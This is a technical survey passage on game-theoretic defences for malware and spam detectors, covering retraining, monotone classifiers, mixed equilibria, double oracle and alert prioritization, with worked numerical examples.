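Suppose θ runs from 0 to 1 and the detector loses 1.2(1 − θ) on the unedited malware, θ after edit B, and 0.3 after edit C. The method starts with only the unedited file and chooses θ = 1, where the loss on that file is 0. The evader replies with B, which causes a loss of 1, so the best achievable loss lies between 0 and 1. With B included, the method minimizes the larger of 1.2(1 − θ) and θ, and both θ and the loss come to about 0.55. Edit C would cause a smaller loss, so the method stops without including it.

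In a zero-sum game, a partial list of edits gives a lower bound on the detector's best loss, and the evader's reply to the current detector gives an upper bound. The method stops when the two bounds are equal. If the number of edits is finite, it eventually stops, although in the worst case the list has to include nearly all of them.

In their 2018 paper on binary features, Li and Vorobeychik extended this approach to evaders with their own costs. They treat each piece of malware as a separate evader. Binary variables select one edit per evader, and constraints require that edit to be at least as good for the evader as every other edit on a list. For a linear detector with the SVM's loss, this gives a mixed-integer linear program. To keep the program manageable, they group the malware into 100 clusters, start with a random list of edits, and add the evaders' best replies to it.

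A partial list of edits no longer gives a lower bound on the detector's loss when the evader has its own loss function. In the earlier example, the evader prefers inserting fifty unused calls, which gives the detector a loss of 0.6, to rewriting a routine, which gives the detector a loss of 0.9. An optimization program that lists only the rewrite computes a loss of 0.9, which is too high, and might therefore reject a detector that would be the best if the list included the insertions. Li and Vorobeychik call their approach exact, but exactness requires a list of every relevant edit, and in practice they often find the replies with approximate searches.

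When the evader had a limited budget for changing words, their detector did significantly better on spam data than an ordinary SVM and Brückner and Scheffer's two continuous Stackelberg filters. This is direct evidence that modelling binary choices helps, although the test used the same kind of evader that their detector was designed to face. The program is slow and handles only a few dozen features.

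### Retraining until the evader finds nothing new

A detector's owner can apply the same idea with ordinary training software. In Li and Vorobeychik's method RAD (retraining with adversarial examples), the owner trains a classifier, computes the evader's best reply for each piece of malware, adds the new vectors to the training data, labeled malicious, and trains again. The process ends when every reply is already in the data, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many vectors. In their experiments it took 5 to 20 rounds. Tong and colleagues hardened their PDF detectors with a version of this procedure.

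Let L_A(w) be the detector's total loss when every evader replies to w, including the penalty on the weights, and let L_N(w) be the ordinary training loss on the original data and all the added vectors. Li and Vorobeychik prove that the lowest possible value of L_A is no higher than L_N(w) for any w. Their proof also establishes a more useful fact about the final detector ŵ:

min L_A ≤ L_A(ŵ) ≤ L_N(ŵ).

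When the process ends, the training data already contain each evader's reply to ŵ. L_N includes the loss on that reply and on other versions of the same file, and none of these losses is negative.

The proof assumes that training finds the classifier with the lowest loss and that the evader's reply is exact and unique. It also assumes that the owner only adds vectors to the training data. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold if the owner reweights the data to restore the balance between malware and benign files, or replaces original examples with edited ones in each minibatch, as is common in deep learning.

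Even when all these conditions hold, the final detector may be far from the best. In the example with edits B and C, the first round again gives θ = 1 and the reply B. Constraint generation would now minimize the larger of the two losses, but retraining minimizes their sum, 1.2(1 − θ) + θ, which is lowest at θ = 1. The evader replies with B again, which is already in the data, so the process ends with the detector unchanged and a loss of 1. The guarantee still holds, because the best possible loss is about 0.55, which is less than 1.

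In a zero-sum game, this shortfall has a limit. If the data contain at most K versions of any malware file, the final detector's worst-case loss is at most K times the best possible. This is because training minimizes L_N, and L_N at the best detector is at most K times that detector's worst-case loss. K is 2 in the example and could be as high as 20 in a run of 20 rounds.

Li and Vorobeychik also extend the guarantee to approximate searches. If the search misses the best reply with probability p_L, the bound on the number of errors grows by an amount that depends on p_L and the required confidence. With 1,000 malware files, a p_L of 1% and 95% confidence, their formula adds about 19 missed files. But the owner has to know p_L, which requires knowing how often a better reply exists than the one the search found.

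The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) compared RAD with the mixed-integer program on Enron email with 30 binary features. RAD's F-measure was nearly as good, and it ran much faster. It also worked with 2,000 features, far too many for the program, and when the owner assumed the wrong editing costs. Retraining didn't significantly reduce accuracy on unedited images of digits, but it may do more harm in malware detection. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites earlier findings that retraining a malware classifier on edited files sharply increases false alarms.

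### Decision trees

Restricting the detector to a suitable class of models can make the evader's reply easy to compute. For a single decision tree, the evader only has to check, for each leaf labelled benign, whether it can meet the conditions on the path there. For example, an evader that starts from the malware [1,0,0] and can only add features can reach a leaf that requires the second feature to be present and the third absent by adding the second feature, but it can't reach a leaf that requires the first feature to be absent. The number of checks grows with the number of leaves. For an ensemble of trees, by contrast, Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the corresponding problem is NP-complete.

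The detector's min-max problem can therefore be written as a single minimization. Binary variables describe which feature each node of the decision tree tests and which label each leaf gives. A malware file counts as an error if the evader can edit it to reach any leaf labeled benign. A mixed-integer solver or a solver for logical formulas can then search for the tree with the fewest errors after the evader's replies.

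Greedy methods are faster because they build the tree one test at a time, choosing each test by its effect on the errors after evasion. But they can miss tests that help only in combination. Suppose a file is malicious exactly when it contains one of two features but not both, and the evader can change neither. A tree that tests both features makes no errors, but testing either feature alone may not separate the classes at all, so a greedy method may test neither. An exact solver finds this tree, but finding an optimal tree is NP-hard even without an evader, so exact training is practical mainly for small trees.

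### Monotone detectors

A detector is *monotone* if adding a feature never lowers its malware score. Against such a detector, an evader who can only add features gains nothing by editing the malware. The bilevel problem then becomes ordinary training, in which the owner looks for the monotone detector with the lowest loss on unedited files and doesn't have to compute the evader's replies.

A linear detector is monotone if it has no negative weights, so the calls weighted −3, −2 and −1 in the earlier example would need weights of at least 0.

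Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, extended this to neural networks by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. If the inputs are non-negative and the units are ReLUs, raising a layer's input never lowers its output, so the whole network is monotone. Features typical of benign files still influence training, because they help set how much malicious evidence is needed to flag a file, but they can't reduce a file's score. Fleshman and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the models and found that evasions fell to almost 0% for malware and 0% for spam.

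The feature map matters too. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which applies non-negative weights to a network that reads a program's graph of functions, reports that later studies evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending bytes. This may have worked because MalConv pads short files with a special symbol. Appended bytes replace some of that padding, so the edit removes part of the network's input as well as adding to it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out a similar problem with histograms. Adding strings to a program raises the proportion of some bytes but lowers the proportion of others, so a purely additive edit can lower a feature.

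The same principle applies to detectors that watch a program run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models whose malware score never falls as the program's log grows, so harmless activity can't hide earlier malicious activity. The detector can also raise an alarm before the program finishes without having to withdraw it later.

### What monotonicity costs

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained and tested a monotone detector on more than a million Windows programs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 62% of malware newer than its training data, a drop of about 13% from an unrestricted classifier. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tried to recover the lost accuracy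 by softening the constraint. The proof of robustness no longer covers a network with some negative weights, though such a network may still resist the attacks in a test.

Incer and colleagues measured the drop on the files as they were, whereas an owner who commits first cares about losses after the evader replies. By that measure, monotonicity can cost nothing. For any detector f, define

f̂(x) = the lowest score that f gives to x or any add-only version of x.

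Adding a feature to x leaves the evader with fewer versions to choose from, so f̂ is monotone. On unedited malware, f̂ gives the score that f would give after the evader's best edit. On benign files, f̂ never gives a higher score than f, so it raises no more false alarms than f does. So if the evader can make unlimited edits without penalty, every detector has a monotone counterpart that does at least as well against a best-responding evader. The counterpart may be impractical to compute, since each score requires a search over all add-only versions, and it may not belong to the class of models the owner can train.

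*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves the related result that, for any set of permitted edits, every robust detector is equivalent to a transformation of the features followed by a monotone function. A detector is robust if no sequence of these edits changes a file's label from malicious to benign. The paper tests models on EMBER's features and on its own set of 40, which includes a section's total entropy and the number of imported functions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random malware file scores higher than a random benign one, followed by the percentage of 200 malware files that stayed detected under all eight attacks.

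| Model | 40 features: AUC, robustness | EMBER: AUC, robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9, 100 | 91.6, 82.0 |
| Monotone network | 69.0, 100 | 87.4, 71.5 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3, 99.0 | 97.5, 75.0 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2, 100 | 92.7, 73.5 |
| Random forest | 94.6, 98.5 | 96.2, 81.0 |

On EMBER, the monotone models were less accurate and less robust than the ordinary ones, because edits can lower many of EMBER's features. On the 40 features, monotonicity reduced the network's AUC by about 21 percentage points, and both the monotone and ordinary networks withstood every attack. However, each attack had only 60 seconds per file, so a stronger search might still evade the ordinary network. The monotone models' guarantee holds however long the evader searches, provided the edits can't lower any of the 40 features.

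### Why the monotone solution is usually not a Nash equilibrium

If the detector can choose only monotone models, the best monotone model for unedited files and an evader who edits nothing form a Nash equilibrium. The evader can't gain by adding features, and the detector already has the best model available to it. This pair is no longer an equilibrium if the detector can also choose an ordinary classifier, as the shares of missed malware in the following example show.

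| | Malware unedited | Benign-looking features added |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone detector | 40% | 40% |
| Ordinary detector | 25% | 95% |

If the evader doesn't edit, the detector gains by switching to the ordinary classifier. The evader then gains by adding features, which makes the monotone detector the better choice again. If editing carries even a small penalty, the evader stops editing once the detector switches back, and the cycle repeats. If editing carries no penalty, the monotone detector and the evader who adds features form an equilibrium in this small table. A detector with more options might gain by learning to recognize the added features.

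A defender who commits to a detector first has a clearer choice. If every evader best-responds, the monotone detector misses 40% of the malware and the ordinary one misses 95%. But many malware writers may not adapt to a particular product. If a share q of the malware comes from evaders who do, the ordinary detector misses 25% + 70%·q, so the monotone detector is better once q exceeds about 21%.

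### When the evader can delete or substitute features

Microsoft has described using monotone models in its own malware detection and notes that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade one. Suppose a monotone detector flags any score of at least 2.5 and a file has two features with weights 2 and 1. Hiding the first feature lowers the score from 3 to 1, so the detector doesn't flag the file. The unedited file is then no longer the evader's best reply, so training on unedited malware no longer solves the Stackelberg game.

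Removing features is harder for some evaders than for others. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out that removing an import requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from its developer may not have. Fleshman and colleagues leave out packing, which hides a program's original features by compressing or encrypting it. They suggest running packed programs to observe what they do. The add-only guarantee also doesn't cover Scano and colleagues' attack on Android detectors, because the attack can hide existing features.

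Substitution combines a deletion with an addition. When an evader replaces one API call with an equivalent one, the first call's count falls and the second's rises, but the sum of the two counts stays the same, so a detector can use that sum as a monotone feature. ERDALT, a system from the same paper, learns such combinations from examples of edited files. It passes the features through a linear layer, trained so that no known edit lowers any of its outputs, and then through a monotone network. If the training data include every change a single edit can make to the features, no sequence of edits can lower the final score, because the edits' effects on the linear layer's outputs add up and none of them is negative.

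On EMBER, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and withstood the attacks on 96.0% of files, compared with 91.6% and 82.0% for the ordinary network. For a random forest, it worked better to discard every feature that the known edits could lower, which gave an AUC of 95.2% and robustness of 100%. Both methods learned from 1,033 edited files, so neither result shows that a detector would withstand a new kind of edit.

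Binary features must be combined differently. If a program contains both equivalent calls and the evader replaces the first with the second, the sum of the two bits falls from 2 to 1. The feature "contains at least one of the two calls" stays at 1, but a linear layer cannot compute it. If each call can replace the other, ERDALT's linear layer would have to discard both. The owner can instead merge the two bits into the "at least one" feature before training, much as Li and Vorobeychik's substitution model groups interchangeable features into classes.

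Merging features protects the detector only if the malware needs at least one of them. If an evader can freely add and remove a feature, a robust detector must give a malware file the same label with and without it. If the evader can do this with every feature, it can turn any malware vector into any benign one, so the only robust detector that catches any malware flags every file. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* avoids this extreme by limiting the size of the edits its guarantees cover, measured by a distance between the object trees of two PDF files. A small limit keeps false alarms low, but the guarantee doesn't cover an evader that makes larger changes.

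## Mixed equilibria over finite sets of edits

An owner can end the cycle between the monotone and the ordinary detector by choosing between them at random with suitable probabilities. Randomizing can also let less malware through than any single detector the owner could deploy.

### Two edits and two detectors

Suppose an evader can make edit A or edit B, and the owner can use detector 1 or detector 2. The table gives the probability of evasion, which the evader wants to raise and the owner wants to lower.

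| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Edit B | 0.2 | 0.6 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable. The evader answers detector 1 with A, the owner answers A with detector 2, the evader answers detector 2 with B, and the owner answers B with detector 1. An owner who must choose one detector should choose detector 2, whose worst evasion rate is 0.6, compared with 0.9 for detector 1.

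If the owner uses detector 1 with probability q, edit A evades with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) and edit B with probability 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q). The first rises with q and the second falls, so the larger of the two is lowest where they are equal, at q = 5/12. Both edits then evade with probability 13/30, or about 0.433. The evader can guarantee the same rate against either detector by choosing A with probability 1/3. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, and 0.433 is the *value* of the game. An owner who used the two detectors equally often would do worse, because A would then evade half the time.

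A linear program finds such odds for a table of any size. Let M(a, j) be the probability that edit a evades detector j, and qⱼ the probability of using detector j. The owner solves

minimize v, subject to Σⱼ qⱼ M(a, j) ≤ v for every edit a, Σⱼ qⱼ = 1 and every qⱼ ≥ 0.

The solution of the linear program's dual gives the evader's probabilities. If the detectors differ in their false alarms, the owner adds Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ to the objective, where bⱼ is the owner's loss from detector j's false alarms. As before, false alarms don't change the evader's best replies.

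With many malware files, the evader chooses an edit for each one. A thousand files with ten versions each allow 10^1000 combined choices. The program avoids listing them by giving each file its own bound vᵢ and minimizing the average of these bounds, with one constraint for each version of each file, or 10,000 in all.

### When an equilibrium exists

Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees a mixed-strategy equilibrium in every zero-sum game where both players have finitely many choices. The theorem does not directly apply when the detector has real-valued parameters, because it then has infinitely many settings, even if the evader has finitely many edits.

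Suppose the parameters θ range over a compact convex set, and the detector's loss on each edited file is continuous and convex in θ. If pₐ is the probability that the evader makes edit a, the expected loss is linear in these probabilities. Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 then gives

min over θ of max over p of Σₐ pₐ ℓ(θ, a) = max over p of min over θ of Σₐ pₐ ℓ(θ, a).

The game therefore has an equilibrium in which the detector is fixed and the evader randomizes. Randomizing does not help the detector because, by convexity, the average of several parameter settings has a loss on every file no higher than the expected loss from choosing among them at random. A linear detector with the logistic loss meets these conditions.

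The example used for constraint generation has such an equilibrium. The detector chooses θ from 0 to 1 and loses 1.2(1 − θ) on the unedited malware, θ after edit B, and 0.3 after edit C. In equilibrium, it sets θ to 6/11, while the evader leaves the file alone with probability 5/11 and makes edit B with probability 6/11. The detector's expected loss is then 6/11 for every θ, so it cannot reduce its loss by changing θ. If the evader always made edit B, the detector would set θ to 0.

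A related theorem, which Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan each proved in 1952, covers games that are not zero-sum. It requires each player's cost to be continuous, and convex in that player's own strategy. The evader's expected cost is always convex in this sense because it is linear in the evader's probabilities. The earlier game with one API call, where the players cycled forever in pure strategies, therefore has an equilibrium when the evader can randomize. The detector sets its weight to about −0.773, which makes the evader indifferent between adding the call and leaving it out. The evader adds the call with probability about 0.54, which makes −0.773 the detector's best weight. The detector's expected cost is about 1.76, but it could get arbitrarily close to 1.47 by committing to a weight first.

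Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition. If the loss is continuous in the parameters and the parameter set is compact, Glicksberg's 1952 theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but the detector may have to randomize. Suppose detectors 1 and 2 are two settings of the same network. Averaging their weights produces a third network that may behave like neither, so averaging is not generally equivalent to choosing between them at random. If every setting lets at least one of the two edits through with probability 0.6 or more, no fixed network can hold the evader's best chance of success below 0.6, while a random draw between settings 1 and 2 lowers it to 0.433.

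An equilibrium exists even when the payoff only counts labels. Such a payoff is not continuous in the parameters, because a tiny change in a weight can flip a label. If the evader can produce N different files in total, a detector can label them in at most 2^N ways. With a fixed collection of benign files, the detectors therefore fall into finitely many groups whose members label these files identically, and von Neumann's theorem applies to the groups.

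The detector never needs a large mixture when the evader has few choices. If file i has kᵢ versions, counting the constraints of the linear program shows that

1 + Σᵢ (kᵢ − 1)

detectors are enough. One file with two versions needs at most two detectors, and a thousand files with ten versions each need at most 9,001. In the convex case, a bound on the evader's mixture follows from Helly's theorem on intersections of convex sets. If the detector has d parameters, the evader needs at most d + 1 combined choices of edits, however many are available. The detector in the constraint-generation example has one parameter, and its opponent mixes two of the three choices.

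### Solving the game without listing every strategy

The linear program requires the whole table, which an owner can seldom write down. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the *double oracle* algorithm, which builds only part of the table. The algorithm starts with a short list of strategies for each player and solves the small game on those lists. It then computes each player's best response, among all strategies, to the opponent's mixed strategy in that solution, and adds both responses to the lists. It repeats these steps until neither response is new.

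Each round also bounds the value of the full game. The evader's success rate when it best responds to the detector's current mixed strategy is an upper bound, because the detector can hold the evader to that rate by keeping the strategy. The evader's success rate when the detector best responds to the evader's current mixed strategy is a lower bound, because the evader can guarantee at least that rate by keeping its own strategy. The difference between the bounds is the exploitability of the current pair of strategies.

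The example takes three rounds if the lists start with edit B and detector 1.

| Round | Edits listed | Detectors listed | Solution of the small game | Evader's best response | Detector's best response | Bounds from the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1 | B against 1 | A | 1 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| 2 | A, B | 1 | A against 1 | A | 2 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 3 | A, B | 1, 2 | A with probability 1/3, detector 1 with probability 5/12 | A or B | 1 or 2 | 0.433 to 0.433 |

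The lists end up holding the whole table, so the method saves no work here. If the table also had an edit C that evades detector 1 with probability 0.3 and detector 2 with probability 0.4, and a detector 3 that lets every edit through half the time, neither would enter the lists, because neither is ever a best response. At the equilibrium odds, C evades with probability 0.358, below the equilibrium rate of 0.433, and detector 3 lets edits through with probability 0.5, above that rate. The same would be true of a million edits as weak as C. Detector 3 would still be the best choice for an owner who could deploy only one detector, since its worst evasion rate is 0.5. An owner who builds a mixture around the best single detector may therefore start with one that the equilibrium mixture excludes.

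McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a robot that had to cross a mapped room while an opponent placed hidden sensors. The method took 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds on a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements. Solving the full linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because it ran short of memory. The algorithm always ends when both players have finitely many strategies, but in the worst case it lists all of them and takes longer than solving the game directly.

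If the search for edits is only approximate, the owner has to raise the upper bound by the search error. The constraint generation method is a one-sided version of the same algorithm. It lists only the edits and optimizes over all detectors at every step.

### Learning the odds by repeated training

*No-regret learning* reaches an approximate equilibrium without solving a linear program. A player adjusts the probabilities of its strategies over many rounds so that its average payoff comes close to that of the best single strategy in hindsight. If the evader does this and the detector best-responds in every round, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

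In the two-by-two game, suppose the evader starts by choosing edits A and B with equal probability. Detector 2 is then the best response, because it loses 0.35 while detector 1 loses 0.55. Edit B does better than A against detector 2, so the evader gradually chooses B more often. When the probability of A drops below 1/3, detector 1 becomes the best response, and the evader shifts back towards A. The probability of A keeps moving above and below 1/3 in small steps, and over many rounds detector 1 is played about five times in twelve.

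Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, apply this idea to a classifier whose opponent can turn each input into one of at most m known versions. In malware detection, these would be the edited versions of each malicious file, and a benign file would have only its original version. The algorithm gives every version a weight and trains a classifier that minimizes the weighted errors. It then multiplies the weight of each misclassified version by 1 + η, where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that those of each file add up to 1. After T rounds, the detector picks one of the T classifiers uniformly at random. The detector's owner can use ordinary training software for each round, since the training set is at most m times its original size.

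Their theorem guarantees that both players come within ε of the best they can do on the training files if T is at least 4n ln m/ε², where n is the number of files and m is the number of versions of each. With 1,000 files, 100 versions of each and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 1.8 million rounds. The factor n seems unnecessary if ε refers to the average error. Applying the standard bound for such weight updates to each file separately gives 4 ln m/ε², or about 1,840 rounds.

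The owner doesn't have to store all those classifiers. Feige and colleagues show that a random sample of about ln(1/δ)/ε² classifiers predicts within ε of the full mixture on all but a share δ of the inputs. An evader would look for the exceptions, so the owner should set δ below one over the number of versions, which leaves none. For 100,000 versions and ε = 0.1, about 1,150 classifiers are enough. Another theorem shows that if the owner chooses among a million possible classifiers, about 170,000 training files are enough to keep the mixture's worst-case error on new files within 0.1 of its error on the training files, with 95% probability.

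These guarantees are practical when the evader has a short list of edits. The algorithm stores a weight for every version of every file, which is impossible for the 2^22,661 add-only versions of a program with 100 API calls. It also assumes that the classifier with the lowest weighted error can be found in each round, which training a neural network does not ensure.

### Choosing which alerts to investigate

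*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) applies double oracle to prioritizing alerts after detection. Detectors raise far more alerts than analysts can investigate, and most are false. If analysts always rank alerts by the same rule, an attacker can choose an attack whose alerts the analysts never reach.

In each period the attacker sees the waiting alerts and launches attacks within a budget. The attacks trigger more alerts. The defender has its own budget and decides how many alerts of each type to investigate. It picks alerts at random within each type, and an attack succeeds if the defender investigates none of the alerts it triggered. If 100 alerts of one type are waiting, two of them come from an attack, and the defender investigates 30, the attack escapes with probability (70 × 69)/(100 × 99), or about 0.49. The game is zero-sum, and a pure strategy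 is a policy covering every situation.

There are too many of these policies to list, so Tong, Laszka and colleagues represent each one by a neural network. A linear program computes how often each player should use each policy found so far, and reinforcement learning then trains a new policy for each player against the opponent's resulting mix. Because the learning method needs continuous outputs but the attacker chooses a discrete set of attacks, the network outputs a probability for each attack, and the attacker has to stay within its budget only on average. In a zero-sum game, this relaxation can overstate the defender's loss at equilibrium but cannot understate it.

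The process stopped in fewer than 15 rounds in their experiments, but they note that it may never stop in general because there are infinitely many policies. They report that the resulting strategies did significantly better than the alternatives in two case studies, on the intrusion detector Suricata and a learned fraud detector. The same learning method trained both the defender and the strongest test attacker, so the tests could miss attacks that the method is poor at finding.

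Double oracle with learned, approximate responses is known as *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) applies PSRO to a game where an attacker and a defender secretly take control of a shared resource from each other. Against the opponents used in training, the PSRO defender earned an average reward of 31, compared with 23 for iterated best response, which trains each new strategy only against the opponent's latest one. Against opponents not used in training, the averages were 32 and 14. The two-by-two game shows the weakness of iterated best response, which would repeat the same four moves forever. Cadet and colleagues say the use of such methods in intrusion detection and malware analysis is still at an early stage.

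Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) have since applied PSRO to a game between an attacker and a detector. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* computes a strategy for detecting false traffic reports meant to mislead navigation apps. Each false alarm lowers the detector's payoff by a fixed amount. But the attacker changes the reported travel times by real-valued amounts, so the difficulty that discrete edits create does not arise.

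Equilibrium methods are sensitive to choices that the model allows but that are impossible in practice. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) show this in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* with an example in which an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and a robot decides whether to fetch it. If the model lets the adversary use the locked cabinet, the adversary does so in equilibrium, and the robot becomes too cautious about cabinets it could open.

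The same thing can happen with feature vectors that belong to no program. Add to the two-by-two game an edit X that the model allows but no working program can implement, with evasion rates of 0.6 against detector 1 and 0.8 against detector 2. The computed equilibrium uses detector 1 with probability 0.7 and has a value of 0.66. A real evader then makes edit A, which also evades 66% of the time. Preparing for the impossible edit has raised the real evasion rate from 0.433 to 0.66, above the 0.6 of detector 2 alone. Lanier and colleagues penalize the adversary for infeasible choices, which requires some way to recognize them. For malware, the owner could try to build the programs that have positive probability in the equilibrium and remove those that fail.

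### When the game is not zero-sum

In the earlier example, the monotone detector missed 40% of malware whether or not the evader edited it, while the ordinary detector missed 25% of unedited malware and 95% of edited malware. Suppose that evasion is worth 1 to the evader and editing lowers its payoff by 0.07. In the mixed equilibrium, the owner uses the ordinary detector 10% of the time and the evader edits about 21% of the time. The owner still misses 40%, as it would with the monotone detector alone. Randomizing helps the owner in this game only if it can commit to the odds first and the evader can learn them. The owner can then use the ordinary detector slightly less than 10% of the time, which makes editing not worthwhile, and it misses only about 38.5%.

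Equilibria are also harder to compute in general-sum games. These games have no single value that upper and lower bounds can converge to, and no known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every two-player game. Some general-sum games have a structure that avoids this difficulty.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a game in which the defender may use any classifier. With probability p the defender faces an attacker, who chooses a feature vector v from a finite set V. Otherwise the defender faces an ordinary user, whose vector follows a known distribution P. The attacker receives a reward R(v) and loses c_d if detected. The defender's payoff is minus the attacker's payoff, minus a penalty for false alarms, each weighted by c_fa.

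A classifier can flag any subset of V, so there are 2^|V| of them. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only |V| + 1, each of which flags every vector whose reward to the attacker is at or above some threshold. The proof has three steps:

- Both payoffs depend on the defender's odds only through π(v), the probability of flagging each vector v.
- In equilibrium, π(v) never falls as the reward rises. An attacker who uses two vectors must get the same payoff from both, so the more rewarding one must carry a higher risk of detection.
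- A random threshold can produce any pattern of probabilities that never falls as the reward rises.

Suppose malicious apps can earn a reward of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how aggressively they collect data, and that 60%, 30% and 10% of benign apps, respectively, look like the malicious apps at each level. One app in five is malicious, c_d is 4 and c_fa is 2. The defender could use eight classifiers but needs only the four that are threshold classifiers.

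| Reward | Share of benign apps | Probability of being flagged | Attacker's probability | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

The defender flags vectors with a reward of 2 or more with probability 1/4, only those with a reward of 3 with probability 1/4, and nothing with probability 1/2. In general, the defender uses each threshold above the lowest one in use with probability equal to the increase in reward at that threshold divided by c_d. The attacker chooses each of the upper two vectors with probability 2P(v), in proportion to its frequency among benign apps. The factor 2 is the value of (1 − p)c_fa/(p·c_d), which makes the defender indifferent about flagging those vectors.

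The game is general-sum only because of the false-alarm term, which doesn't affect the attacker's choice. It therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, and a linear program can solve it. If the defender plays its equilibrium mixed strategy, it gets at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker does.

The model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues consider this reasonable for malicious apps, which do harm before a store removes them, but not for spam, which earns nothing if the filter stops it. Malware that a detector blocks before it runs resembles spam in this respect. Their attacker can also choose any vector in V, without starting from a particular piece of malware or losing any payoff by editing it. |V| + 1 is far smaller than 2^|V|, but V can contain 2^m vectors when there are m binary features. The defender avoids a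 number that large only if the rewards take few distinct values.

*Integer programming games*, which Köppe, Ryan and Queyranne introduced in 2011, describe the edits more directly. Each player chooses a whole-number solution to a set of linear constraints, such as a byte limit or the rule that the second API call requires the third. If the constraints leave finitely many choices, Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. A pure equilibrium may not exist, and Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso proved in 2018 that deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ is the class that contains the hardest bilevel programs.

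In practice, the evader can compute an exact best response to a mixture of linear detectors. Suppose the owner draws detector j with probability qⱼ. The evader solves an integer program with a binary variable for each feature and another, yⱼ, for each detector. A constraint allows yⱼ to be 1 only if the edited vector gets past detector j, and the program maximizes Σⱼ qⱼyⱼ minus the editing costs. This problem is harder than the one against a single linear detector, since finding independent add-only edits that beat two linear detectors at once is already a form of the knapsack problem. An algorithm can add these responses to short lists of strategies and solve the small game again, as in double oracle, but each small game needs a Nash solver instead of a linear program.

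### What the evader can do about the draw

The value of 0.433 depends on the assumption that the evader knows the odds, chooses one edit and then faces one draw. McMahan and colleagues make the same assumption in their robot game, and say it is justified when a player either cannot observe the opponent's choice or observes it too late to respond. Neither condition holds for a malware writer who tests files against a product at home.

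If the evader can see which detector is active before editing, it makes edit A against detector 1 and edit B against detector 2. It then evades with probability 5/12 × 0.9 + 7/12 × 0.6 = 0.725. Antivirus software on a personal computer is vulnerable to this because the code that randomly selects the detector runs on a machine the evader can control.

Retrying can do more damage. If the table gives shares of malware files, edit A gets 90% of files past detector 1. If each scan also draws a detector anew and a failed attempt carries no penalty, the evader can make edit A and resubmit the file until detector 1 is drawn, so at least 90% of files eventually get through. Two attempts are enough to raise the rate to at least 62.8%. If the defender uses only detector 2, resubmitting the same file changes nothing, and trying both edits gets at most 10% + 60% = 70% of files through.

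| What the evader can do | Evasion rate against the mixture | Evasion rate against detector 2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Make one attempt without seeing the draw | 0.433 | 0.6 |
| See the draw before editing | 0.725 | 0.6 |
| Retry without limit | at least 0.9 | at most 0.7 |

Tong, Laszka and colleagues design their game to avoid both problems. The defender can draw after all of a period's alerts have arrived, so the attacker cannot see the result in time to use it. The attacker may try again in the next period, but each attempt uses part of its budget. The defender also draws independently in every period, so the attacker learns nothing new about the odds from past draws.

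A vendor that scans files on its own servers could tie the draw to the file, for example by computing it from the feature vector and a secret key, so that the same vector always gets the same detector. An evader could still get a new draw by changing a feature that doesn't affect the score, so the vendor would also have to limit queries. Alternatively, the vendor could permanently assign one detector to each customer's machine. Of 1,000 machines that receive the same malware, about 433 would then let it through on average, compared with 600 if all of them used detector 2. But if one infected machine is enough to enter a company's network, an evader who targets ten machines has a 99.5% chance of reaching at least one that uses detector 1.

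Drawing a new detector for each scan also affects benign programs. If only detector 1 wrongly flags a program, a user who scans it ten times has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one false alarm. If the developer complains, the vendor may be unable to reproduce the false alarm.

A mixture offers no more protection than its best member against an edit that evades every detector in it. If some edit evades both detectors 80% of the time, the value is at least 0.8 whatever the mixing probabilities, and detector 2 alone achieves that. Detectors with the same features and training data may well share such weaknesses. An evaluator therefore has to attack the mixture as a whole, because an attack designed for one detector at a time can miss the edit that evades them all. The evasion rates that Al-Dujaili and colleagues measured on their six networks don't establish how well a mixture of those networks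 would resist evasion, because each attack used the gradients of the network it targeted.

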